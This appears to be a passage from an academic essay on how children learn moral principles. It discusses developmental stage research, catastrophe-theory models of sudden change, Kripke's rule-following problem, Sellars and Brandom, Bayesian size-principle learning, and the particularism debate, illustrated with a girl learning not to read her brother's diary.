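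These results fit shifting mixtures of stages better than sharp steps, but most come from comparing different people at one time. A person's answers may also be mixed because the stories differ. *Stages of moral judgment development*, an analysis of 55,319 completed tests, found that the same stage was harder in some stories than in others. A girl could therefore give postconventional answers about Heinz and conventional ones about another story for years without being in transition. The analysis also found that the stages came in the expected order and that the answers were compatible with a single underlying dimension, along which people could move evenly or in bursts.

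Some critics suspect that this dimension is partly political. Scores on the test typically correlate with political attitudes at 0.40 to 0.65, and postconventional thinkers tend to be more liberal. Rest and colleagues answer that correlated things can still be distinct, like height and weight, and that the scores predict other results even after controlling for political attitudes. That is a fair answer, but with correlations this high, some of the apparent gradual gain in moral understanding may be a gradual change in political opinion.

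### Settled years and unsettled ones

In a study published in 2001, Lawrence Walker and his colleagues interviewed about sixty children and adolescents repeatedly to test whether development alternates between two phases. In a consolidation phase, a child gives most of her reasons at one stage, and the rest tend to come from the stage below. In a transition phase, her reasons are more mixed, and more of those outside her main stage come from the stage above. The researchers found cycles of this kind, and a child's mix of reasons helped predict whether she would soon move up a stage.

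If they are right, a parent should expect neither steady progress nor a sudden change. The girl might say for two years that one doesn't read diaries, then spend a confusing year saying several different things, and then become consistent again. But she could go through these phases without jumping from one grade to the next.

In 2002 the psychologist Theo Dawson pooled four sets of interviews that different teams had collected over thirty years, and analysed them with the Rasch model, which places people and tasks on the same scale. Here, a task is reasoning at a given stage about a given dilemma. A person at level *p* has a 1/(1 + e^(*d* − *p*)) chance of succeeding at a task of difficulty *d*. She succeeds half the time when the task is at her own level, 88 per cent of the time when it is two units below, and 12 per cent of the time when it is two units above.

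Dawson found that the difficulties clustered by stage, with gaps between the clusters, and took this as support for stages as distinct ways of reasoning. If the stages were only labels for parts of a continuous progression, one would expect the difficulties to be spread fairly evenly. She also found evidence of an extra stage between Kohlberg's third and fourth, so her results support the existence of stages but cast some doubt on how many there are.

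Gaps in difficulty between the tasks of successive stages don't show that people develop in jumps. Suppose all the stage 3 tasks have a difficulty of 0, all the stage 4 tasks have a difficulty of 10, and a girl's level rises at a constant rate. From level 2 to level 8, she succeeds at stage 3 tasks at least 88 per cent of the time and at stage 4 tasks at most 12 per cent of the time, so she looks settled. From level 8 to level 12, her success rate at stage 4 tasks climbs from 12 to 88 per cent, so she looks unsettled. Her success rate follows an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly in the middle but has no jumps. Steady growth could therefore produce the alternation between settled and unsettled periods that Walker found.

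### How a smooth cause can produce a jump

It is also possible for a smooth cause to produce a real break. Van der Maas and Molenaar (1992), in *Stagewise Cognitive Development*, describe such breaks with catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics about sudden changes that result from gradual ones. Its best-known model is the cusp:

x³ − bx − a = 0

For the girl, x could stand for how she judges, with low values for judging by the rule and high values for judging by the principle. The variable a pushes her from one towards the other, and might be her experience of cases where the rule works badly. The variable b determines how far apart the two ways of judging are, and might be how strongly each reinforces itself. These are only guesses, and psychologists don't agree on what a and b would be even for simpler kinds of thinking.

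The solutions of the equation are the values at which x can come to rest. x is like the position of a ball rolling in a landscape whose height is x⁴/4 − bx²/2 − ax. If b is zero or negative, the landscape has a single valley. As a changes, the valley moves and the ball moves smoothly with it. But when 4b³ is greater than 27a², there are two valleys with a ridge between them, so the ball can rest in either valley but not on the ridge.

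If b is 3, then 4b³ is 108, and there are two valleys as long as a lies between −2 and 2. The table shows where the ball rests as a slowly rises and then falls.

| Value of a | x while a is rising | x while a is falling |
|---|---|---|
| −2.1 | −2.01 | −2.01 |
| −1.9 | −1.99 | 1.18 |
| 0 | −1.73 | 1.73 |
| 1.9 | −1.18 | 1.99 |
| 2.1 | 2.01 | 2.01 |

As a rises from −1.9 to 1.9, x rises only gradually. When a reaches 2, the lower valley disappears and x jumps from −1 to 2. If a then decreases, the ball stays in the upper valley until a reaches −2, when x drops from 1 to −2. When a is 0, the ball could be in either valley, depending on where it was before. Mathematicians call this dependence on the past hysteresis.

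The mathematician Christopher Zeeman illustrated it with a dog that is both frightened and angry. A frightened dog has to become very angry before it attacks, but once attacking, it carries on even when its anger has partly cooled. Zeeman never tested this model rigorously, as van der Maas and Molenaar point out, but if the girl's development followed a cusp, she might keep to her rule through a long series of awkward cases and then give it up after one that was no more striking than the others. Her parents would probably overestimate the importance of that last case. She would also go on judging by the principle even if awkward cases later became rarer.

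Van der Maas and Molenaar count a sudden change as a genuine jump only if its causes changed smoothly. If a classmate photographed the girl's own diary and sent the pictures round the school, she might see the point of privacy by the next morning. That change would be sudden because its cause was sudden, so we wouldn't need a cusp to explain it.

### Signs of a jump

The physicist Robert Gilmore derived eight signs of this kind of jump, and van der Maas and Molenaar matched them to methods that psychologists already used or could use. In moral judgement, the signs would look roughly like this.

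| Sign | What one would see |
|---|---|
| Bimodality | Scores form two peaks, one for judging by rules and one for judging by principles. |
| Inaccessibility | Hardly anyone stays between the peaks. |
| Sudden jump | A small change in the cause moves a person from one peak to the other. |
| Hysteresis | She moves up at a higher level of the cause than the level at which she would fall back. |
| Divergence | Two children who start out almost alike end up far apart. |
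| Divergence of linear response | Close to a jump, a small disturbance has a large effect. |
| Critical slowing down | Close to a jump, she takes longer to settle after a disturbance. |
| Anomalous variance | Close to a jump, her answers vary more than usual. |

The first five signs appear when there are two valleys. The last three can appear earlier, so a researcher might use them to tell that a jump is near. The case for a jump is strong only when several signs occur together, because a single sign can have another cause. For example, an S-shaped rise can also produce two peaks, because children pass through the middle quickly.

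Much of the evidence comes from children's understanding of quantity. Before a certain age, many children think that a ball of clay changes its weight when someone rolls it into a sausage. In 1970 Peter Bentler published test results for 560 children aged four to eight, and their scores formed two clear peaks. He had expected a third peak, for children who partly understood, and concluded that the results did not support stages. Van der Maas and Molenaar conclude the opposite, because in their model partial understanding is unstable and children shouldn't stay there long. Brenda Jansen and van der Maas later reported evidence of hysteresis in another task, in which children predict which way a balance will tip. Some children began to consider the weights' distance from the centre when the researchers made it large enough, and kept doing so as the researchers reduced it again.

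Research on moral judgement has produced evidence on only a few of the signs, mostly from studies that weren't testing the cusp. The mixed reasons that Walker found before a move up look like anomalous variance, and so do the inconsistent scores of transitional people on the Defining Issues Test. But answers also vary most in the middle of an S-shaped curve, because a person's chance of success there is near one half. Dawson's gaps resemble inaccessibility, but they are gaps between tasks, whereas the cusp predicts a gap between people. On the Defining Issues Test, three of the six types consist of people with mixed schemas. That fits poorly with a middle region where nobody can stay, although the researchers' cutoff of 15.705 partly determines how many people fall into those types.

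Detecting a sudden jump would require testing the same people every few weeks, and the long-term studies left much longer gaps. Nobody seems to have looked for hysteresis, divergence or critical slowing down in the development of moral judgement. Hysteresis would be the most informative, because an S-shaped curve doesn't produce it, but it is hard to test for because a researcher has to reduce the cause as well as increase it. He can't take away the girl's experience of awkward cases, but he could give her stronger and stronger hints about why diaries are private until she starts to reason from the principle, and then weaken them. If she kept reasoning from the principle, he would have to rule out that she was only remembering the earlier hints.

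## Can a finite set of cases teach a principle?

Suppose a girl's parents have stopped her from reading her brother's diary, opening her mother's letters, scrolling through her father's phone and searching her grandmother's desk. At least two principles fit all four cases. The first, about possession, is that people decide who handles their things. The second, about disclosure, is that people decide who learns what they keep to themselves.

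One evening her brother is talking to a friend behind a closed door, and she can hear every word from the landing. The possession principle lets her listen because she would not be touching anything of his, but the disclosure principle forbids it.

Her parents could also teach her this fifth case, which would rule out the possession principle. But another principle would still fit, such as one that ends people's control over what they disclose when they die. It would permit her to read her great-grandfather's letters, which the disclosure principle might forbid. More lessons would rule out more principles but never leave only one.

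The four original lessons fit more rules than these examples suggest. Suppose there are just twelve kinds of prying, and a rule either forbids or permits each kind. There are then 2¹², or 4,096, possible rules. The lessons eliminate all but 2⁸, or 256, and exactly half of those forbid listening at doors. She therefore learns nothing about this fifth case from logic and the four lessons alone. Most of the 256 rules are silly, but she has to draw on something besides the lessons to dismiss them.

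### Plus and quus

The girl's parents presumably know which principle they mean, even if she has to guess. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a deeper problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagined a pupil who has learned to keep adding two and does so correctly up to 1,000. The pupil then writes 1,004 and 1,008, and insists he is going on in the same way. His teacher never mentioned this step, so it is not obvious what makes the pupil wrong about what the teacher meant.

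The American philosopher Saul Kripke turned this into an argument about what anyone means by a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets it out. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise 5

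Every sum you have ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus. The sceptic says that to go on as before, you should answer 5 when asked for 68 + 57. You can't reply that you always intended the answer to be 125, because you had never considered that sum. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* quotes Kripke's point that he had given himself only a finite number of examples.

The sceptic grants you perfect access to every fact about your past behaviour and states of mind, and claims that none of them makes it true that you meant plus. If you say that you had learned a general method, such as counting two heaps together, she asks what you meant by "counting". If you say that you were disposed to answer 125, she redefines quus so that it differs from plus only for numbers too large for you to have any disposition about. Your dispositions also can't answer her question about what you ought to say,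 because they are only facts about what you would say.

Kripke's argument shows that past use and training do not by themselves determine what someone meant. It doesn't show that the answer is 5, or that people are unsure how to add. Nor does it prove that nothing determines meaning, because Kripke could examine only the candidates he knew of, and philosophers still defend several of them. He called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable".

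The solution he found in Wittgenstein gives up the search for a fact about the individual. People say that someone means plus when his answers agree with theirs often enough. This works fairly well for arithmetic, where they nearly always agree. It works less well for morality, since a girl who is the first in her village to see that servants also have a claim to privacy will disagree with everyone around her. A defender could say that the village settles only what the word "privacy" means, and that she can use the word in its ordinary sense to argue that the villagers treat their servants badly.

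Her case differs from the pupil's in another way. If her parents meant the possession principle and she guesses this, she has fully learned their lesson, but she may still be wrong about whether to listen at the door. A principle is supposed to explain why actions are wrong, and parents can be mistaken about that.

### Rules for applying rules

A second rule cannot fully settle how the girl should apply the first, because she also has to know how to apply the second. Suppose she follows the rule "don't read private things" and finds a postcard on the mat. To decide whether it is private, she consults a rule that something is private if the writer meant only certain people to read it. She then needs a third rule for working out what the writer meant, and a fourth for applying the third. If following a rule always meant consulting a further rule, she could never decide whether to read the postcard.

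She does one or the other, so at some point she must apply a rule without consulting another. Wittgenstein concluded that a person can grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that this grasp shows in what the person goes on to do. He said much less about how a learner acquires it, beyond mentioning training and custom.

### Conforming because of a rule

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars addressed the regress in "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954). If a child learns English by obeying the rules for English words, she must already understand those rules in some language, and she must have learned that language by obeying rules as well. It is easy to avoid the regress by saying that her speech merely conforms to the rules without her obeying them, but Sellars thought this made the conformity look accidental.

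Sellars found a third possibility in the dance by which a bee shows other bees where food is. The bee has no idea of the dance as a whole, yet the pattern of the dance helps to explain each turn, because natural selection favoured bees that danced it. Sellars called this pattern-governed behaviour. *Sellars on Following a Rule* quotes his 1974 definition, by which such behaviour shows a pattern because the tendency to produce it has been reinforced, not because anyone producing it intends the pattern.

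Adults shape children's behaviour much as natural selection shaped that of the bees. Sellars (1969) distinguished two kinds of rule in *Language as thought and as communication*, and O'Shea (2018) also explains the distinction in *Inferentialism, Naturalism, and the Ought-To-Bes of Perceptual Cognition*. A rule of action states what someone ought to do, so only someone who understands it can obey it. A rule of criticism states how things ought to be, and it can apply to things that understand nothing. For example, clock chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour, even though clocks can't obey rules.

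"Small children ought to leave other people's diaries alone" can therefore be a rule of criticism for a three-year-old and give her parents a rule of action, which is to get her to leave the diaries alone. They take the diary out of her hands and praise her when she walks past it. Eventually she conforms because of the rule, even though only her parents understand it.

This stops the regress for the learner, who can start without understanding any rule. But it partly moves the difficulty to her parents, who must have learned the rule from their own trainers. Sellars could say that the first trainers descended from animals that shaped one another's behaviour without any idea of a rule. That is plausible, but it leaves the origin of rules about as obscure as before.

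His account also does not resolve the underdetermination. Two families could correct their daughters for the same four kinds of prying, even though one family holds the possession principle and the other holds the disclosure principle. In Sellars's sense, the girls would conform because of different rules, yet they could have exactly the same habits, which might include listening at the door.

### From conforming to obeying

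To obey the rule, the girl has to understand it and act on that understanding. Sellars has a good account of what she could then do. He holds that knowing something means being able to justify it, and that having a concept means knowing what follows from applying it and what rules it out. Robert Brandom, an American philosopher who built on Sellars's work, gives the example of a parrot that says "That's red" whenever it sees something red. As O'Shea quotes him, the parrot does not treat this as incompatible with "That's green", so it has no concept of red.

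A girl who says "that's private" about a letter and then tells her whole class what is in it is like the parrot. She would be treating "private" as a word with consequences if she kept quiet about a letter she had seen by accident, thought her brother could give her permission to read his, and objected when he read hers without asking.

Sellars thinks the girl comes to grasp the principle through more training. Her parents correct her use of words such as "private", "because" and "ought", as they earlier corrected what she did with the diary. In time she can correct herself, and later a younger cousin. This sequence is believable, and correcting the cousin is a useful milestone because she has to compare what he did with what he should have done.

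But a patient enough trainer could drill her in each of these replies too, and Sellars doesn't explain when a drilled reply becomes an understood one. He would probably say that understanding is just making enough of these moves, reliably and in the right connections. If he is right, asking when she began to obey the rule is like asking on which day between the ages of ten and fifteen she became principled. If not, his account is incomplete. Either way, he explains what obeying a rule is better than he explains how conforming turns into obeying, because his mechanism, selective reinforcement, accounts only for the conforming.

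### Rulebooks and clean records

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom criticises two simpler views of what it is to be bound by a rule. One is regulism, the view that being bound always depends on an explicit rule. This leads to the regress, because people can apply an explicit rule correctly or incorrectly, and another explicit rule would have to settle which.

Regularism, the view that a rule is nothing more than a regularity in what people do, can't account for mistakes. Suppose the girl leaves the diary shut every day for a year except 3 March. Her conduct fits "leave it shut" with one lapse, and "leave it shut except on 3 March" with none. Nothing in her conduct determines which regularity is the rule, so it can't make what she did on 3 March a mistake.

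Sellars avoids both views. His learner doesn't need to consult a rule, and her conduct is more than a regularity because the rule is one of its causes. Brandom proposes that rules exist in practice before anyone states them, because people treat one another's actions as correct or incorrect. Her brother, for example, treats the reading as wrong when he gets angry on 3 March.

One can object that his anger only adds one more item to a finite record and, like her conduct, fits several standards. He may object to her reading the diary at all, or only to her reading it in March. Brandom accepts that treating something as wrong can itself be right or wrong, and doesn't try to reduce rules to facts that involve no rules. This preserves the difference between a mistake and a correct action, but does little to explain how a child first comes to recognise it.

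### The size principle

Children learn rules from a handful of cases, whatever makes it true that they have learned one rule and not another. Bayesian statistics offers an account of how they could do so sensibly. A learner starts with a prior probability for each candidate rule, which is how likely she thinks the rule is before she sees any examples. She then multiplies each prior by the probability of getting the examples she sees if that rule were correct.

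To calculate the second probability, suppose that a teacher picks *n* examples at random from the cases a rule covers. If the rule covers *size* kinds of case, then

P(examples | rule) = (1/size)ⁿ

provided that the rule covers all the examples. If even one of them falls outside the rule, the probability is zero. This formula is called the size principle, and it favours the narrowest rule that fits.

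We can return to the twelve kinds of prying and leave aside everything else people do with one another's belongings. The disclosure principle forbids all twelve. We'll assume the possession principle forbids only eight, because the other four, such as listening at doors, don't require touching anything. The girl starts with no preference between the two principles, and the four lessons she has had fit both.

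| | Possession (8 kinds) | Disclosure (12 kinds) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability of the four examples | (1/8)⁴ = 1/4,096 | (1/12)⁴ = 1/20,736 |
| Probability after the examples | 84% | 16% |

The odds favour the possession principle by 20,736 to 4,096, or about 5 to 1. If her parents had meant the disclosure principle, all four of their examples would have involved touching something only by chance, with a probability of (8/12)⁴, or about 20 per cent.

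If her parents meant the disclosure principle, she has reasoned well but reached the wrong answer. More examples of the same sort would make her more confident in that answer. After eight, the odds for the possession principle would be about 26 to 1. But a single lesson about listening at doors would rule out the possession principle, so parents who want to teach a wide principle should choose examples that differ as much as possible.

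The calculation also depends on why the girl got these four examples. Parents seldom choose examples at random. They mostly scold a child for what she has just done. If she has never listened at a door, she will have had no lesson about it, whichever principle her parents hold. Both principles then predict her lessons equally well, and the odds stay even. So she has to consider why her parents corrected her, as well as what they said.

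### Acts and outcomes

Many people think it is worse to cause harm than to allow it. This distinction is usually explained as the result of emotional reactions, or of an innate moral grammar like the innate grammar Noam Chomsky proposed for language. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues instead used the size principle to explain how people might learn the distinction. In a talk on this work, Nichols (2015) took the principle from research on how children learn words. A child who hears a new word applied to three Dalmatians, and to no other dogs, has some reason to think it means "Dalmatian" rather than "dog".

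An act-based rule forbids bringing about an outcome, and an outcome-based rule also forbids letting it happen. A boy who sees a tin of paint tipping over and walks away breaks the outcome-based rule "don't let there be paint on the carpet", but not the act-based rule "don't spill paint on the carpet". The act-based rule covers fewer cases, so the size principle favours it if every example a child hears is about someone spilling paint.

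*Learning social rules* (2016) describes an experiment in which participants saw sample violations of a rule and judged which new cases also violated it. When the samples were all of someone causing an outcome, participants extended the rule to other actions and other outcomes of the same sort, but not to people who had failed to prevent an outcome. The size principle predicts this result, and participants needed neither an emotional reaction nor a moral grammar to reach it. But people who already expect rules to be about actions would have answered in the same way.

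Another result from the same research suggests that people do have such an expectation. Ayars and Nichols (2017) point out in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that Nichols and his colleagues had found that a single sample violation was enough for participants to infer that a rule was act-based. The size principle gives only weak support after one example. If the outcome-based rule covered twice as many cases, the odds in favor of the act-based rule would be just 2 to 1. The rest of the participants' confidence must have come from what they already expected.

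The expectation that a new rule will be act-based could be innate, but Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn it from the rules they meet, most of which are act-based. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called this kind of general expectation an overhypothesis. For example, someone who has opened several bags of marbles, each containing only one colour, can take a single blue marble from a new bag and expect the rest to be blue. If Ayars and Nichols are right, a person who grew up with mostly outcome-based rules should expect a new rule to be outcome-based.

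In *Rational rules*, Nichols extends the approach to a "principle of liberty", under which anything the rules don't forbid is allowed. A girl whose parents only tell her what she must not do has reason to believe in some such principle, since parents who wanted her to ask before doing anything new would have had to tell her what was permitted. If nobody has mentioned phones, she could then conclude that she is allowed to read her friend's phone.

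These inferences are a rational way to find out which rule other people follow, but they don't show that the rule is a good one. May's *Review of Nichols* lists parochial rules that Nichols explains in the same way, including rules that let only men vote and rules that ban stealing from one's own community but not from outsiders. A boy who has heard people condemned for robbing their neighbours, and never for robbing strangers, could reasonably conclude that the rule doesn't cover strangers. If his elders think so too, he has learned their rule correctly. To get beyond it, he would have to ask what is wrong with robbing a neighbour and notice that the answer also applies to strangers.

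### Learning how much people count

A learner might do better by looking for the considerations behind other people's decisions than for a list of forbidden acts. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) presents a computational model of a learner that assumes people choose by weighing the welfare of everyone their choice affects, and tries to infer how much weight they give each person.

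Suppose a girl's aunt gives up an evening to help her own son. The aunt loses 2 units of welfare and her son gains 3. If she gives her own welfare a weight of 1, she must give his a weight of more than 2/3, since otherwise his gain would not outweigh her loss. She then refuses to give up a similar evening for a neighbour's boy, who would also have gained 3, so the weight she gives his welfare is below 2/3.

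Two choices reveal little about the aunt and nothing directly about anyone else. The model learns more through hierarchical inference, which means learning about particular people and people in general at the same time. If the girl assumes that weights depend on relationships, such as being family or a neighbour, her aunt's choices are evidence of how the aunt would treat a nephew the girl has never met. If her uncle chooses similarly, she can start to infer how her whole family thinks. According to Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, this lets a learner generalise from a few judgements to an unlimited range, including judgements about unfamiliar people and situations. An overhypothesis about marbles works in much the same way.

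Besides predicting other people, the learner in *Learning a commonsense moral theory* has what the paper calls meta-values, which guide how she changes her own weights. She moves them towards the weights of people around her and tries to make them consistent with her own attachments. Suppose the girl becomes close friends with the neighbour's boy. She now cares about him far more than her family's attitude to neighbours allows. One way to restore consistency is to give all neighbours more weight. The paper uses changes of this kind to explain how a society's values can shift within a few generations.

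This is a possible answer to Rawls's open question of how attachment to particular people turns into commitment to a principle. The girl generalises because giving one boy special weight is inconsistent with the rest of what she thinks. But she could also remove the inconsistency by making him an exception or seeing less of him. The model also demonstrates that such learning is possible, but it isn't evidence that children learn this way. Even a child who did would learn how much people count in her family's decisions before she had any view about how much they ought to count.

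### What the learner brings

Both statistical accounts work by limiting what the learner considers. The girl in the worked example considered only two principles and thought them equally likely. If she had at first thought the disclosure principle five times as likely as the possession principle, her four lessons would have left her undecided. If she had thought it a hundred times as likely, she would have needed twelve lessons that fitted both principles before she favoured the possession principle.

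Her list of candidates matters as much as her priors. If she considers only the two principles, she ends up 16 per cent confident that listening at doors is forbidden. If she instead considers all 256 rules that fit her lessons, gives them equal priors, and applies the same size principle to the same four examples, the probability is 36 per cent.

Kleiman-Weiner (2019), in *Précis for “Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence”*, argues that children's experience contains no explicit moral information, so "something else inside the mind must make up the difference". He thinks it is the ability to picture other people as having their own beliefs, desires and intentions. That ability would help the girl, because she could hardly consider the disclosure principle without some idea of what her brother wants other people to know.

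Experience can supply some of the rest. A girl who keeps a diary may find the disclosure principle likely from the start. A parent who explains in one sentence why letters are private can raise its probability more than a dozen further scoldings would, but only if the girl can understand the explanation.

No number of examples can raise the probability of a principle that is not among the girl's candidates. In the 1970s the philosopher Jerry Fodor went further, arguing that if people learn concepts by testing hypotheses, they must already be able to think those hypotheses, so they can't acquire any really new concept that way. A common reply is that people build new ideas by combining old ones. At seven the girl may already know what it is to have a secret, to choose and to be left out of a choice. Years later she may combine these into the thought that her brother should choose who knows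 his secrets. The size principle can then help her judge how well that thought fits what her parents taught her, but it doesn't explain how she came to have it.

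## Does mature moral judgement consist in grasping a principle?

A girl can grasp the principle behind her parents' lessons only if there is one. At fifteen she says that people have a claim over what they disclose and to whom. A natural explanation is that she judges well because she knows this principle. Some philosophers think instead that she can state a principle because she has learned to judge well, and that the principle leaves out much of what she knows.

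### McDowell's kind person

McDowell (1979) argues in *Virtue and Reason* that a kind person notices when a situation calls for kindness, and that this is all the reason she needs to act. But someone who noticed only feelings would often act wrongly. If a girl lets her tearful brother keep a bicycle that belongs to their cousin, she spares his feelings but wrongs the cousin. A kind person therefore has to notice people's rights as well, and by the same argument anything else that might matter. McDowell concludes that the virtues are all parts of one ability to see what a situation requires.

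McDowell finds it implausible that any reasonably adult moral outlook could be written down as general principles from which, given the facts of a case, a person could deduce what to do. However subtle the code, he thinks, applying it mechanically would sometimes strike even its author as wrong, although she hadn't changed her mind about anything. Parents who keep adding clauses to a rule about private things are in this position. If McDowell is right, they will never finish, and morality is not codifiable.

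His opponent will ask what makes the girl's judgements about the diary, the phone and the folded note consistent if no formula connects them. Suppose she argues with a friend about the note, runs out of arguments and can only say "But don't you see?" The opponent will say that either she knows a formula she can't yet put into words, or there is nothing to see and she is just deciding what to call right.

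McDowell answers with Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who has a formula to follow, "add 2", but writes 1,004 after 1,000. Everything the pupil wrote and said up to 1,000, including "I'm adding 2 each time", fits a mental mechanism that goes wrong at that point as well as one that keeps producing the right numbers. So although people tend to picture understanding the formula as having a mechanism of the second kind, that picture adds nothing to our confidence that the next pupil will write 1,002. McDowell, following the American philosopher Stanley Cavell, thinks this confidence rests on people's shared sense of what is similar to what. Since even adding 2 depends on that shared sense, the opponent can't reject a moral judgement for depending on it too.

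This removes an objection to the idea that morality is uncodifiable, but it doesn't show that the idea is true. Arithmetic depends on shared responses just as much, yet anyone can write down the rule for adding 2. McDowell supports the claim that every moral code fails somewhere only by appealing to how such cases strike people. A utilitarian, who thinks one principle about happiness covers every case, will say that those reactions are mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if moral principles fell short only in the way that all rules do, this would pose little threat to traditional moral theory.

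McDowell is more convincing about learning. Parents show a girl what to do in a few cases and talk a little about why, and she goes on to new cases by herself. This is no less remarkable if she has learned a formula, because she would have had to guess one that her parents can't state. McDowell says instead that such teaching changes which similarities she notices. That avoids the guesswork, but he attributes the change to human nature and a shared way of life, which hardly explains why four lessons about diaries and letters should make her notice disclosure instead of possession.

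McDowell does describe how the mature person handles a conflict. Suppose she has been looking forward to a party and finds that a friend is in trouble and needs comforting. Several facts could move her, and which one stands out to her reflects her outlook. Once her friend's trouble stands out, the party no longer gives her any reason to go out. McDowell says the stronger reason "silences" the weaker one, where most people would say "outweighs". This is plausible for the party but less so for the note, because even if the girl is right to open it, her brother's claim still counts for something, and she probably owes him an explanation.

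On McDowell's view, someone could fully understand what the girl has learned only if they saw situations at least nearly as she does. One could define the top grade for people who already share enough of her outlook, but a parent who sees nothing wrong with reading diaries couldn't use the definition. To help a child reach that grade, McDowell can offer only what parents already do, which is to give examples and hope the child catches on.

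### Reasons that change sides

The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy goes further than McDowell. He is the best-known defender of particularism, the view that moral thought doesn't depend on principles. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he calls principles "at best crutches" that a morally sensitive person wouldn't need and that might even lead her astray.

His main argument starts from holism about reasons, the claim that a feature which counts in favour of an action in one case may count against it in another. Suppose the girl knows a story that would make her brother laugh at dinner. His laughter is a reason to tell it. But if the story is about their cousin's stammer and the cousin is at the table, her brother would laugh just as much, but his laughter would be a reason to keep quiet, because it would hurt the cousin.

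Generalists, who think that moral thought depends on principles, can reply that the laughter was only part of the reason. On their view, the whole reason was that her brother would laugh *and* nobody would get hurt, and this always counts in favour of telling a story. Dancy would answer that only the laughter counts in favour. The fact that nobody would get hurt is no reason to tell a story, since it is equally true of saying nothing. He calls this kind of fact an enabling condition, because it allows the laughter to count as a reason.

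Dancy is right about the difference, but particularism doesn't follow from it. One can write a principle that includes the difference: making people laugh counts in favour of a remark, unless the laughter is at the expense of someone present, in which case it counts against. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who defend principles in *Principled Ethics* (2006), point out that reasons can vary in regular ways like this. They think Kant treated happiness similarly, as a reason only when its pursuit is consistent with the moral law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dancy replies that if reasons vary, any true principle would be a "cosmic accident". But the principle about laughter doesn't look like an accident, because the cousin's hurt explains why the laughter counts against the remark.

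A particularist could then look for a case in which somebody's hurt, too, counts for an act rather than against it. Dancy thinks that even the virtues vary in this way. Wiping the sweat from a torturer's brow would be considerate, but the act would be no better for that. Others accept only part of this view. In Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory*, Garrett Cullity examines a weaker particularism, on which some considerations count for an act in one case and against it in another, while others always count the same way. If this is correct, a mature person needs a few principles and a good deal of judgement about everything else.

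Richard Holton's compromise keeps moral principles but gives up on a complete list of them. He reads "lying is wrong" as "if an act is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong", where "that's it" means that no other principle overrides this one, given the facts. The girl could hold that reading a private note is wrong, and that's it. When she suspects a plan to kill someone, the "that's it" condition fails and another principle overrides the first. Every correct verdict would then follow from some principle, although no finite set of principles would yield all of them. On this view, she can already be principled at fifteen and still have more principles to learn later in life.

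If Dancy is right, it is harder to say what experience teaches. He compares learning from experience to learning the word "and". Someone who knows only that "and" joins two statements will not understand "the smoke rose higher and higher", or a parent who finds a child downstairs at midnight and says "And what do you think you're doing?" A competent speaker knows a range of things the word can do, and can follow new uses that resemble none of them exactly. Similarly, the girl would know a range of differences secrecy can make. She would check whether it matters with the note rather than infer that it must because it mattered with the diary.

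Smith (2006) reports in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement* that Dancy even allows that a principle can serve as a "reminder" of the importance a feature can have. The girl's remark about disclosure could be such a reminder. But if it guides what she looks for, and if each exception to it needs an explanation, it already does most of what people want from a principle.

### Whether there has to be a pattern

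In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), the philosophers Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that particularists can't explain how anyone learns the word "right". They begin with how moral judgements depend on facts. We hear that a man broke a promise, and think he acted wrongly. Then we hear that he had to break it to save a life, and change our minds. Finally we hear that many more people died as a result, and go back to our first view.

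The argument's next premise is that two actions can't differ in rightness unless they differ in some non-moral way. If we listed every possible right action in entirely non-moral terms, either the actions on the list would have something in common that wrong actions lack, or they wouldn't. If they didn't, learning some of them would be like learning fifty winning lottery numbers, which is no help in guessing the fifty-first. But children learn "right" from a limited number of examples and apply it to new ones mostly as other people do. So right actions must have something in common, and a principle could state it.

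One reply is that the cases do have something in common, but only people with the right concerns can see it. Cruel acts might include a joke, a silence and an accurate remark about somebody's weight. Someone who doesn't understand why cruelty matters might find nothing that these share and that harmless jokes and silences lack. Philosophers call morality "shapeless" if its patterns disappear in this way when we describe the cases in purely non-moral terms. In *Shapelessness and predication*, Tsu finds no compelling argument against shapelessness in the work of Jackson and his colleagues, and concludes that particularism remains a live option.

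Even if nobody could find the pattern without already caring about cruelty, someone who did care could collect the cruel acts and later discover what they have in common. People could recognise water long before anyone knew what it was made of. To rule this out, particularists must show that there is nothing to discover, which is much harder. The girl's principle about disclosure is awkward for them because what her brother wants other people to know is an ordinary fact about him.

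A second reply is that people can learn a pattern without being able to state it. Most adults can hear that a sentence in their own language is ungrammatical, but few could say which rule it breaks. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can accept this, since their argument requires only that a pattern exists. But if nobody can state the pattern, grasping it can't mean being able to explain it, and the girl's explanation at fifteen would be at best a rough summary of what she knows. There would still be a pattern for a definition to capture, although perhaps nobody could write that definition.

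The argument is also weaker for hard cases than for easy ones. It starts from the observation that people who learn from different examples mostly agree, so it supports a shared pattern only where they agree. Two people who learned "right" equally well may disagree about how strong the signs of danger must be before the girl opens the note. One of them may have misapplied the shared pattern, or they may have learned slightly different patterns.

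### Why a wise person might need principles

McKeever and Ridge base an argument on what Aristotle called practical wisdom. A fully wise person would judge reliably in any situation she might meet. They argue that this would be impossible unless only a limited number of considerations can be reasons, and only a limited number of further facts can strengthen, cancel or reverse those reasons, and do so in regular ways. A complete set of exceptionless principles would then describe the reasons and how these further facts affect them, and the wise person would grasp this set at least implicitly.

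Critics reply that nobody is that wise. The philosopher Mark Schroeder thinks that a more modest wisdom doesn't require exceptionless principles, and Uri Leibowitz describes moral wisdom as a broad skill that can still fail in a completely new situation. They seem to be right about actual people. An ideal judge might need a complete set of principles, but it doesn't follow that a sensible fifteen-year-old or her grandmother has one.

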